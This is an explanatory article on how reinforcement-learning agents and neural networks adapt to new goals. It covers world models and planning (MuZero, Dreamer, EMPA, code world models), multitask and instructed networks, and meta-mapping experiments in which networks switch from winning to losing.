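A world model learns to predict which state follows from a given state and action, so it estimates the rules P(s′ | s, a). It keeps the individual steps that successor features add together. If someone builds a wall between squares 2 and 3 of the corridor, the agent has to correct only two predictions, one for each side of the wall. It can then work out new values for every square.

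The same model can be used for many goals because the reward is not part of it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates the next state, which depends on the environment, from the reward, which depends on the task. Zhu also points out that people use "world model" for many other things, including programs that generate video.

### Value iteration in the corridor

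Value iteration is the textbook method for turning a model and a reward function into a policy. It starts by giving every state the value 0. It then sweeps through the states again and again, replacing each value with

V(s) ← max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The maximum is over the actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. In the corridor each action has only one possible result, so the sum has one term. The formula resembles the Q-learning update, but value iteration uses the model's predictions of what comes next, whereas Q-learning requires the agent to take real steps to find out.

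Suppose the agent learned how the corridor works while the reward was at square 5, and the reward then moves to square 1. With a discount of 0.9, and with each sweep using the values from the one before, the calculation goes like this:

| | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After sweep 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

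In the first sweep, only the step from square 2 into square 1 earns a reward. The second sweep gives square 3 a value of 0.9 × 1, and the third gives square 4 a value of 0.9 × 0.9. A fourth sweep would change nothing. From square 3, a step left is now worth 0.9 and a step right 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent turns left without having gained any new experience.

A model also solves the problem of playing to lose because, unlike the Q-values, it records where action A leads. The agent can use the model to find that A can lead to a final score of 0, so it chooses A over B, which is certain to give 4 points.

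Frostbite has too many states to go through one by one, so a program has to search from the current state instead. It usually takes only the first action of the best sequence it finds, then searches again.

### What MuZero's model leaves out

A model helps with a new goal only if it predicts the things that goal depends on. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi better than any person, has a model that may not predict them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program works. One network turns the observation into a list of numbers. A second takes that list and an action, and predicts the next list and the reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from any list. MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. It spends most of its simulations on actions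 that have looked good so far or that have a high probability under the predicted policy.

Training corrects only the predicted rewards, policies and values, so the lists don't have to describe the game. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) provides the theory behind this. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates to those functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that a value-equivalent model can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task, and can therefore outperform an ordinary model of the same size.

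In Frostbite, a value-equivalent model could ignore the score on the screen, just as the DQN could. A player who wants exactly 300 points could not plan with a model that ignores the score.

He and colleagues tested MuZero's model on other policies, though not on other goals. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the models predicted with the real ones. Predictions a step or two ahead were nearly exact. The errors grew with every further step, even for the agent's own behaviour, and they were larger for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the first two games, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

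The researchers then removed the predicted policy from the agents' search and replaced the predicted values with random play. In pole balancing, this search did much worse with the learned model than with the true rules. In the other two games, search with the learned model failed completely. The predicted policy seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

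A new goal often requires actions that the old policy rarely takes. MuZero would then have to plan where its model is least reliable, using a policy trained for the old goal to guide its search. This is an inference from tests with a fixed reward, but MuZero probably could not avoid the problem without more training.

### Models that predict what the agent will see

The Dreamer programs learn a model that has to represent the whole image. In DreamerV3, an encoder compresses each image, and a second network predicts the next compressed state from the earlier ones and the action. As *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, small separate networks predict the reward and whether the game continues. A decoder network reconstructs the image. The policy learns from imagined sequences of compressed states, so it can train without playing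 the game.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3 and reports tests in which either the reward or the picture was kept from shaping what the model learned. DreamerV3 depended mostly on the picture, so its knowledge of the game comes largely from a source that doesn't change with the goal. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone. It practised entirely inside a model with two billion weights and then found diamonds in the real game.

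But a Dreamer agent acts from a trained policy, and that policy is as tied to one reward as the DQN's. For a new goal, someone has to supply the new reward and train another policy in imagination. This takes no further play but does change weights. The policy is smaller than the world model, though. In the version of DreamerV3 that *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) used, the world model had 17 million weights and the policy had 1.8 million.

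*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) tests this kind of reuse. Its agents explore without task rewards. The rewards for a task then train a separate reward predictor and policy, but do not update the world model. In this article, an agent's performance counts as zero-shot if the agent has not yet collected experience for the task. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter definition, which would exclude these agents because their policies have trained on the task's reward.

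### Goals given as pictures and sentences

Some robot programs plan with the model at the moment they act, and take a picture of the desired result as the goal. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. An encoder turns the current camera picture and the goal picture into lists of features.
2. The program draws many random sequences of actions, and the model predicts the features each one would lead to.
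3. The program keeps the sequences that come closest to the goal's features, draws new ones like them, and repeats this several times.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

The weights stay fixed during planning. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used this approach to make a robot arm reach for, grasp and move objects in surroundings it had not trained in. The system's encoder had learned from over a million hours of internet video, and its model of the arm had learned from a small amount of robot data without rewards.

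A picture usually specifies more than the goal. A Frostbite screen with 300 points on it also shows floes and bears in particular places, and the program would try to match those too. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds that a goal picture may reveal information the agent wouldn't have in real use, and that words are a more natural way to specify many tasks.

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each predicted future with a sentence. Its planner solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and visual cues. Ten networks that turn pictures and instructions directly into actions averaged 22% after further training. In a second simulation, the planner completed all 70 trials, while one of the direct networks completed 37. Another planner, which used a leading vision-language model to interpret the instructions, also completed all 70, so the result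 is stronger evidence for planning than for this particular model.

### EMPA, a program that works out the rules

Neural world models need a lot of data. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a program that learns a game in minutes, as people do. They call it EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. Its world model is a short list of rules in a language for describing simple video games:

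- **Objects:** whether each class of object moves, how fast, and whether it chases or avoids anything.
- **Contacts:** what happens when two classes of object touch. There are 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying an object or picking it up, and an effect can depend on what the player is carrying.
- **Endings:** which class of object has to disappear for the player to win or lose.

With ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible lists of rules. EMPA starts by treating them all as equally likely, then rates each list θ by how well it explains the states s that followed from the actions a:

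p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ).

EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, so it can learn a great deal from a single collision. If a rule later fails, EMPA adds a condition to it.

This makes it worthwhile to touch objects deliberately. In a game based on Zelda, EMPA first watches how the spiders move, then plans a path to one object of each kind to learn what touching it does. After picking up a key, it tries the other objects again in case the key has changed what they do, and learns that touching the door now wins the level. If it finds that a class of objects can be removed, it also tries removing every object in that class, since that might end the game.

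EMPA plans by simulating possible futures under the most probable rules. If the player wins by collecting every diamond, the planner looks for a state with no diamonds left. It also gives credit for each diamond collected and for moving closer to the next one, and it discards simulated states that contain nothing new. A long-term search covers up to 1,000 simulated states, and EMPA doubles that limit each time it fails to find a plan. It plans again if it or something dangerous nearby ends up somewhere the simulation didn't predict.

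Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with twenty people playing each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could guess what it did from its appearance. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken).

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs, better or worse, on 79 of the 90. A factor of ten is a loose standard for matching people, but the neural networks were much further away. An improved DQN was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the Zelda game, people and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 actions, while the DQN took 100,000 actions to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million. Rainbow, a more advanced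 successor to the DQN, did no better on average.

Much of EMPA's advantage came from built-in knowledge. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it knew which object it controlled and which were walls. Most importantly, the games were written in the same language as EMPA's hypotheses, so the correct rules were among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't know how well the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. They also don't consider the comparison with neural networks a fair contest, because the networks start without this knowledge. The comparison is better evidence of how much good assumptions help than of how a machine could acquire them.

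Tsividis and colleagues also write that EMPA "could be extended" to pursue new goals, such as losing as quickly as possible or touching each type of object exactly once, because its planner can take any goal. They did not try this. Some of the 90 games were variants with a different way to win, but no participant played two variants of the same game, so the results don't show how well people switch between them.

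EMPA's planner guides its search with partial credit, which comes from goals about removing or keeping objects. For another kind of goal, such as finishing on 300 points, probably either someone would have to write new guidance or the planner would have to search with very little to guide it.

### World models written as programs

EMPA's language can describe only simple games. Several later systems have a language model write the rules in Python instead. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that acts in a game while GPT-4 writes and corrects a program that explains what happened. The program predicts both the next state and the reward.

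In one of Tang and colleagues' grid games, the agent learned to open a door with a key and walk to a target. The next game had the same rules but a new instruction, "open the door", which the agent carried out without any practice. GPT-4 often failed to produce a usable reward function when the researchers only asked for one. WorldCoder therefore requires the program to allow at least one plan that earns the reward, and GPT-4 has to revise any program that doesn't. This requirement also encourages the agent to explore, because it always has a plan that, according to the program, could earn the reward.

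WorldCoder can't handle chance, and it needs states made of discrete symbols. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to games with dice and hidden cards. A language model reads a game's rules and records of random play, then writes a program to simulate the game. Every recorded move becomes a test, and the language model keeps correcting the program until it passes them all or runs out of attempts. Tree search then chooses moves using this program. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the ten.

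Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a similar system that beat the same language model 29–1 at Connect Four, but the title refers to models that predict accurately and still lose. This may be because the tests cover only recorded moves, while a strong player reaches positions that random players rarely reach.

For a single goal, it can be easier to write the policy directly. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote a controller for Pong and revised it after each game, and the controller scored +18. WorldCoder and PoE-World, which both plan with written models, scored −19 and −17. But the controller is a policy for winning, so someone who wanted to lose at Pong would have to rewrite it, whereas a planner with a good model would need only a new reward function.

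It is also unclear how much a strong language model gains from writing its world model as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested such an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then compared several versions of the agent, including one that kept only written notes about how the game worked and one that also had to maintain a program. Requiring the program lowered the score in three of four settings.

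A third version had to simplify its program regularly and check it against everything it had observed. This version always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point, but it used about two to three times as many tokens as the version with notes. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version with notes completed all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than people needed on their first attempt. Every version could write short scripts, so the comparison does not show that these agents can do without code.

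### What planning costs

Searching for a plan takes time even when the model is perfect. With five possible moves at each step, there are almost ten million sequences of ten moves, and a game of Frostbite can last hundreds of moves. WorldCoder learned the rules of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban within 50 actions but could not solve levels with five or more boxes, because finding a plan was too hard.

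Slow planning matters less when the game pauses until the agent acts. EMPA had up to 24 hours for each game, which paused while it planned, whereas the games kept running while people thought. Rodionov's agents typically took more than four hours per game. In Frostbite, the ice floes keep drifting whether or not the player has chosen a move. A planner can do some of its planning in advance, as people seem to do when they rehearse goals, but only for goals it can foresee.

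Long plans also magnify small errors. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake is enough to ruin a plan. If the mistakes are independent, a plan of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Search can make this worse, because a planner that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome will sometimes pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

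Replanning during a task keeps errors from building up. The robot programs replan after every action, and EMPA replans when the game departs from its predictions in a way that matters. But a new plan can't undo a step that has already ruined the goal. If a Frostbite player who wants 300 points enters the finished igloo because of a bad prediction, replanning can't remove the extra 2,400 points.

Finally, the agent must have explored whatever the new goal depends on. If the corridor agent always started on square 4 and stepped right, its model would have no information about square 1, and value iteration would not find the reward there. Such gaps are more likely when an agent has learned to play well for one goal, because it soon stops trying anything else.

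EMPA is less prone to this because it often keeps looking for other ways to win after finding one. Tsividis and colleagues note that people usually stick with the first way that works, so the extra searching can make EMPA somewhat less efficient in the original game. It would be an advantage if the goal then changed.

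## Setting up one network for many tasks

A planner can take up a new goal immediately, but it needs time to search. A network can respond faster if it has learned several tasks in advance and is given a signal indicating which one to do. Lake and colleagues wrote that networks need "reconfiguration" to add tasks, citing three models of how the brain switches between tasks. All three can switch between familiar tasks without changing their weights, but a new kind of task takes more training or design work.

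### Three models of task switching

Rougier, Noelle and colleagues (2005), in *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control*, modelled the prefrontal cortex, which people rely on to follow a rule and to drop it when it stops working. Their network was shown objects that differed along five dimensions, such as colour, size and shape. It learned four tasks: naming a feature, judging whether two objects match, picking the smaller of two features, and picking the larger. Only one dimension mattered at a time, so the right name for a blue circle was "blue" when colour mattered and "circle" when shape did.

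A layer of 30 units represents the prefrontal cortex and holds a steady pattern of activity that strengthens the relevant dimension in the rest of the network. An unexpected reward stabilises the pattern, and the absence of an expected reward breaks it up so that another can form. When the relevant dimension changes from colour to shape, the network makes some errors, the pattern for colour breaks up, and others replace it until the rewards return. Searching among patterns of activity the network already has is much faster than learning new weights. With some of these units removed, the network kept following the old rule for longer, as patients with damage to the front of the brain do.

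Learning the patterns was slow. The network was nearly perfect on its training objects after about 20,000 trials, but the weights in the prefrontal layer took about 140,000 trials to settle. The network then gave the right answer for 85% of objects it had never seen in the task being tested. Networks trained on only two of the four tasks made over four times as many errors on such objects after the same number of trials. With two tasks, a network can manage with separate patterns for each, whereas four tasks favour a single pattern for each dimension, which all the tasks can use. The test used new objects in familiar tasks, so it doesn't show how the network would handle a fifth task.

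The second model, Spaun, handles a wider range of tasks. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) describes it as a network of 2.5 million simulated neurons that takes images of characters as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include copying a handwritten digit, recalling a list, counting and completing a number pattern. The letter A followed by a number specifies the task. A part modelled on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, then changes how information flows between subsystems for memory, movement and other functions. Spaun uses the same subsystems for many tasks and can do the tasks in any order.

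The researchers gave Spaun this ability by setting its weights beforehand with an optimisation method, not by having it practise. The weights change during use in only one task, in which Spaun learns which of three choices brings the most reward. According to the article, some new tasks would be straightforward to add because the subsystems aren't specific to any task. But presumably a designer would have to work out the steps of each new task.

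Collins and Frank (2013), in *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, built a network that learns sets of rules and when to use each set, as people do when they learn one set of keyboard shortcuts for a Mac and another for a PC. One circuit chooses a set of rules from the context, such as a colour. A second circuit chooses an action from the chosen rules and the current stimulus, such as a shape. The second circuit delays its response while the first is still choosing, so the network, like people, responds more slowly after a switch between sets of rules.

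This arrangement makes learning slower at first. With two colours and two shapes, the network needed about 22 repetitions of each combination, compared with 7 for a simpler network that learned every combination separately. An error could come from choosing the wrong rules or the wrong action, and the network had to learn which. The extra learning helped when a new colour called for an old set of rules, because the network could reuse them. But old rules could also slow learning. If a new set shared one response with each old set, the network took longer to recognise it as new than if the new set shared none, because an old set still earned rewards half the time. Collins and Frank found that old rules both helped and hindered people too.

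They also wrote a mathematical model of the choice between reusing rules and starting afresh. Suppose the learner has met n contexts, and Nᵢ of them used rule set i. Before it has any evidence about the next context, the probabilities are

P(rule set i) = Nᵢ / (n + α) and P(new set) = α / (n + α).

Say five of six computer programs used one set of shortcuts and the sixth used another. If α is 1, the learner gives the common set a probability of 5/7 for the next program, the rare set 1/7 and an entirely new set 1/7. A larger α raises the probability of a new set, which reduces the harm from misleading similarities between programs but also the benefit from real ones.

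### Interference and ways to avoid it

Networks have trouble retaining several tasks because training on one task changes weights that another needs. A betting game shows this problem in a network with only one weight. Let the input x be 1 for a strong hand of cards and −1 for a weak one, and let the output be 1 for a high bet and −1 for a low bet. The network should output x if the goal is to win and −x if the goal is to lose.

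If the output is wx, winning requires w = 1 and losing requires w = −1. Training on winning pushes the weight up, and training on losing pushes it down. The squared errors for the two goals add up to

(w − 1)² + (w + 1)² = 2w² + 2,

which is smallest when w = 0. A network that trains equally on both goals therefore ends up making the same middling bet on every hand. If it trains on winning first and losing afterwards, it forgets how to win.

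One remedy is to give each task its own output with its own weights. The tasks can still share the earlier layers, which might learn to tell a strong hand from a weak one. This removes the conflict at the output, but each new task needs a new output that has to be trained.

Another remedy is to tell the network which task it is doing. Let c be 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Simply adding the cue to the output, as in wx + vc, doesn't help, because the right bet is the product cx and no weighted sum of c and x equals that product. A network with two units between its inputs and its output can solve the problem:

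output = max(0, x + c) + max(0, −x − c) − 1.

| Goal | Hand | First unit | Second unit | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Strong | 2 | 0 | High |
| Win | Weak | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Lose | Strong | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Lose | Weak | 0 | 2 | High |

When the goal is to win, the cue silences the second unit for every hand, and when the goal is to lose, it silences the first. The cue therefore acts as a gate that can reverse the network's response to a hand, even though the weights are the same in every row. Designers can also build gates into a network, as Rougier and colleagues did.

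A more flexible option is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. In the betting game, it would only have to learn to set w = c. The betting network's weights then change with the goal, but the hypernetwork calculates them without further training.

All these methods have to balance sharing against separation. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off in brains. Separate activity for each task reduces interference but limits how much learning one task can help with another, while shared activity helps learning carry over but increases interference. Badre explained why people perform worse when they switch tasks in much the same way. A network with fully separate parts for playing to win and playing to lose would never confuse the two goals, but it would have to learn twice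 what makes a hand strong.

### Shared parts in a network with 15 tasks

Trained networks often share parts between tasks even when training doesn't require it. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 simple tasks like those researchers give to laboratory animals. In most of them, the network receives one or more directions on a circle and has to respond with a direction. It may have to remember a direction after it disappears, respond in the opposite direction, or categorize the direction it received.

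The networks are recurrent, which means that their activity feeds back into them. Without the random noise that the researchers added in training, the activity h changes over time according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b).

Here u is the input, W_rec and W_in are weights, b is a constant for each unit, and τ sets the speed. The function σ is nearly flat for negative numbers and rises steadily for positive ones. The input includes a rule, a list of 15 numbers with a 1 for the current task and a 0 for each of the others.

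The rule stays the same throughout a trial, so its only direct effect is to add a fixed amount to each unit's input. This can still change what the network computes because σ is curved. A unit that the rule pushes far down hardly responds to its other inputs, while one pushed up responds strongly, much as in the betting game. The rule also determines the network's activity when the direction appears, and so how that activity then develops.

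To see what the networks had learned, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. Two of the tasks require the network to remember a direction, then respond in that direction for one task and in the opposite direction for the other. In both tasks, the network stored the answer as a position on the same ring of fixed points. While the direction was shown, the rule determined which side of the ring the activity moved towards. When the researchers gradually changed one rule into the other, the fixed points moved smoothly and none of the important ones appeared or vanished.

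Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable pieces dynamical motifs. They also found them in much larger networks without noise, so limited capacity alone does not explain the sharing. Silencing groups of units confirmed that the network relied on the motifs. Without a group needed to turn a remembered direction into a response, the network got worse at tasks with a delayed response but not at the others.

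The motifs also made some new tasks easy to learn. The researchers trained networks on every task except one, which required remembering a direction and responding in the opposite direction. They then froze all the existing weights and trained only the input weights for a new rule, one per unit. A network of 256 units has 256 of these weights, compared with 65,536 between its units. The networks learned the new task quickly, and their performance on the old tasks could not get worse because the weights for those tasks stayed the same.

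Training on two tasks prepared a network about as well as training on all 14, provided that one of the two involved responding in the opposite direction and the other involved remembering. Networks that had never been trained to give opposite responses learned the new task much more slowly or not at all. Two tasks that required the network to compare directions in an unusual way were also hard to learn by this method. A new rule can recombine parts the network has already learned, but it is a poor way to create a missing one. Even in the easy cases, the network needed some training before it could do the new task.

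### Unseen tasks from written instructions

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, removed that last bit of training for many tasks by replacing the arbitrary rule with a written instruction. They used 50 tasks similar to those of Driscoll and colleagues, such as responding in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli, or of the weaker. A language model already trained on large amounts of text turned each instruction into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network received that list compressed to 64 numbers. Each network trained on 45 of the tasks, with 15 wordings of each instruction, and then attempted the other five without practice.

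| How the network learned which task to do | Correct on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| Instruction read by GPT-2 | 57% |
| Count of each word in the instruction | 64% |
| Instruction read by a larger GPT-2 | 68% |
| Instruction read by the larger Sentence-BERT | 83% |
| Hand-written code listing the parts of the task | 88% |

The arbitrary code gives no information about a new task, so its 39% reflects what all the tasks have in common, such as waiting for a signal before responding. Sentence-BERT did best, probably because its training included judging how the meanings of two sentences are related, whereas GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word. Simple word counts beat the smaller GPT-2 because much of what distinguishes these tasks is in words such as "stronger" and "weaker". All these language models are small and old, so their ranking is weak evidence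 of how current ones would compare.

When the researchers gave the network the instruction for a different unseen task, its performance fell sharply, so it was using the meaning of the instructions. However, it had usually trained on tasks closely related to the unseen ones. When the researchers left out four to six tasks from the same family together, the best networks given instructions scored 71% and 72%, and the network given hand-written codes scored 72%. The codes described each task completely but did no better, so the remaining errors probably came from skills the network hadn't practised rather than from misunderstanding the instructions.

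Riveland and Pouget also tried making the code for a new task by adding and subtracting the codes for other tasks. Their stimuli came through two separate channels. To get the code for "respond to the weaker stimulus in channel 1", they started from "weaker in channel 2", subtracted "stronger in channel 2" and added "stronger in channel 1". This raised the score of the network with arbitrary, unrelated codes from 39% to 60%. The network had apparently learned some of the relationships between the tasks from the tasks themselves. Networks with instructions scored much higher still when the researchers combined their codes in the same way.

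### Shared activity in monkeys' brains

Tafazoli and colleagues looked for shared parts in the brain by recording from two monkeys as they switched between three tasks. In each task, the monkeys saw an object whose colour ranged from red to green and whose shape ranged between two basic shapes. They answered by looking at one of four targets in the corners of the screen. In the shape task, they judged the object's shape and chose between the two targets on one diagonal. In the colour task, they judged its colour and chose between the two targets on the other diagonal. In the mixed task, they judged its colour but used the targets from the shape task.

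The researchers trained a program to read the object's colour from the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex during the colour task. It also worked during the mixed task, even though the monkeys' eyes were moving in different directions. Another program, trained to read the response direction during the shape task, worked in the mixed task too. Within a trial, the strength of the colour signal predicted the later response signal, but only along the diagonal that the current task used. The mixed task therefore seems to combine part of the colour task with part of the shape task, much as the new task did in Driscoll and colleagues' networks.

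The monkeys also seemed to use something like a gate to reduce interference. Nobody told them when the task changed, so they had to work it out from their rewards. In the mixed task, they were right 62% of the time at trial 15 after a switch and 77% at trial 75. After a switch from shape to colour, the colour signal grew stronger over these trials and the shape signal weaker.

Tafazoli and colleagues found less sharing of the colour signal in other parts of the brain, which may help to keep tasks apart. The evidence is weaker than for the artificial networks, because recordings show only that the activity is similar, whereas Driscoll and colleagues could silence units and see which tasks the network then did worse on. The monkeys had also practised all three tasks for months. The researchers say further work is needed to test whether shared activity makes new tasks easier to learn.

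*Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making* suggests that the brain may arrange tasks in a continuous "task space", with related tasks close together, so that it can handle a new situation by interpolating between familiar ones. This would help a player who has practised scoring 200 and 400 points and now wants to score 300, but it is less clear how it would help someone who has only ever tried to win and now wants to lose.

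### Turning winning into losing

In *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, Lampinen and McClelland (2020) tested that change of goal directly. They proposed that "try to lose" changes different games in a similar way, so a network can learn the change from some games and apply it to another. They call such a change a meta-mapping because it maps one task's representation to another's.

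Their network loses at poker, a game at which it has practised only winning, in these steps:

1. It turns examples of ordinary poker into a task representation, a list of numbers. Each example consists of a hand, a bet and the reward the bet earned.
2. It takes the representations of winning and losing at several other games, and from these pairs it builds a representation of the change itself.
3. A hypernetwork uses that representation to set the weights of a smaller network. The smaller network takes the representation of winning at poker as its input, and its output is a representation of losing at poker.
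4. The hypernetwork uses this new representation to set the weights of the smaller network again, and the smaller network chooses the bets.

If z stands for a task representation, step 3 is

z(lose at poker) = F(z(win at poker)),

where F is the smaller network with the weights for "switch to losing". The same smaller network both plays the games and transforms their representations. Training alternates between the two jobs. For example, the program might build F from winning and losing at two games, apply it to winning at a third, and adjust the networks so that the output comes closer to the representation of losing at the third. A hypernetwork also worked better than giving the task representation to the network as an extra input.

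Lampinen and McClelland proved that the simpler method of adding a fixed list of numbers to the task representation isn't enough. For example, the change that turns "green is good and yellow is bad" into "yellow is good and green is bad" also has to turn the second task into the first. If each task has a single representation, no fixed list can do both, because the two directions need opposite numbers.

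### Results for people and the network

In the card experiment, a player receives two cards and makes one bet. Each of the five games had eight variants, one for every combination of three optional changes, one of which was playing to lose. The network trained on 36 of these 40 tasks. The remaining four were the poker variants in which the aim was to lose, so the network had to learn about playing to lose from the other four games.

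The researchers also taught 19 people one poker-like game and then told them to lose. Neither the people nor the network had practised losing at poker before the test, and neither received feedback during it. The score is the expected earnings from a player's bets, as a percentage of what the best possible bets would earn under the current goal:

| Player | Trying to win | Trying to lose |
|---|---|---|
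| Network | Nearly 100% | 85% |
| People | 64% | 64% |

The network did better than the people at both goals, but its score fell after the switch, while the people's average did not. Individual results varied widely, with some people doing better after the switch and some worse. With only 19 people, the 95% interval for their average at losing ran from 55% to 72%, so a modest fall or rise is possible. The network and the people also had different experience. The network had practised losing at four similar games. The people had learned only one game in the experiment, but they had known for most of their lives what it means to lose on purpose.

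This is direct evidence that people can reverse a goal without practice, which Lake and colleagues had only conjectured. But the game is much simpler than Frostbite. A single bet settles each hand, so a player who knows what each bet is likely to earn can lose by choosing the worst one. This rules out the situation in the earlier example with actions A and B, where an action that looked good to a player trying to win led to the lowest score. An earlier article, *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping* (Lampinen and McClelland, 2019), describes losing at such games as completely inverting a learned Q-function. The network managed to work out this inversion from other games.

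In a second experiment, the agent had to make several moves in a row. It moved around a small room with objects of two colours, a good one that earned points and a bad one that lost them. In one type of game, it picked objects up by moving onto them, and in the other it pushed them off the edge. The agent trained on five pairs of colours. For four of them, either colour could be the good one, but for the fifth, red was always good and blue always bad. In the test, blue was good and red was bad, so the agent had to seek out blue objects and avoid red ones, the reverse of what had earned points in training.

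Lampinen and McClelland compared three ways of telling the agent about the swap. They could build the change from examples of swaps with other colours, build it from the words "switch colors", or leave out the transformation and simply describe the new task in words. The scores are percentages of the best possible reward:

| Method | Picking up | Pushing off |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation learned from examples | 88.0% | 71.7% |
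| Transformation given in words | 69.2% | 74.9% |
| Description of the new task alone | −92.8% | −79.7% |

You would expect a score near −100% from an agent that kept collecting red objects and leaving the blue ones, so the agent with only a description had evidently changed its behaviour very little.

The transformations clearly worked, but it is less certain how well. For pushing with a transformation from examples, the 95% interval ran from 42% to 95%. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking performance on the other test game, so the scores may be somewhat higher than if training had used no knowledge of the new tasks.

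### Why the description failed

The descriptions followed a regular pattern. "Pick-up, red, blue, first" meant that the first colour, red, was good, and replacing "first" with "second" meant that blue was good. The agent had learned what both words meant for the other colour pairs. But red and blue had only ever appeared with "first", so the agent could get every reward in those games by reading the colours and ignoring the last word. Training did not require it to treat "second" as important for red and blue, much as training did not require CoinRun agents to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

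The transformation avoids this because its input is the task the agent already knows, and its training consists entirely of swapping good and bad. An agent that ignored the swap would have failed every training example. Lampinen and McClelland similarly explain that the network learns an explicit operation for what the swaps have in common, instead of having to infer it from the wording of separate tasks.

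The benefit of transformations seems to come from applying them at test time, rather than from better task representations learned in training. Better representations should help the agent even when it is given only descriptions, but an agent that had also trained on transformations showed no statistically detectable improvement in that test.

A network with only descriptions did as well as one with transformations when the tasks were to recognise kinds of object, such as red triangles. Each new kind of object in that experiment closely resembled several from training, and transformations had a greater advantage when the resemblance was weaker. Riveland and Pouget's networks also did well with instructions alone after training on 45 tasks. So the failure with red and blue shows what can happen when training covers few combinations, not a general limit of language.

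### What the transformations need

A network needs practice to transform its tasks in this way. In the colour game, it practised the swap on four pairs of colours in both types of game. For poker, it practised losing at the other four card games. Researchers had to choose the relationships and supply the matching pairs of tasks, which Lampinen and McClelland call an important limitation. The 2019 article adds that a network may need retraining for changes unlike those it has practised.

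With enough practice, the network can also use new transformations. In one experiment, each task was to calculate a polynomial, a formula such as x² + 3y, and the transformations included squaring the formula and multiplying it by a constant. The network trained on 20 transformations and scored 89.0% when it applied them to new formulas. It scored 85.5% with 16 new transformations, each of which it inferred during the test from 60 pairs of formulas. If it left the formula unchanged, it scored only 4.3% with the trained transformations and 19.3% with the new ones. In the object-recognition experiment, the network became good at new transformations after training on 32 others, and in 40% of runs it was perfect. An agent that had practised swapping good and bad colours could also swap good and bad shapes.

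A network of this kind would probably need to practise winning and losing at a range of other video games before it could play Frostbite to lose. Finishing on exactly 300 points would require practice at turning "win" into "reach a given score", and touching every floe once would require another kind of change. The network would also have to learn all the skills involved, because a new task representation can't supply a skill that is missing from the network's weights.

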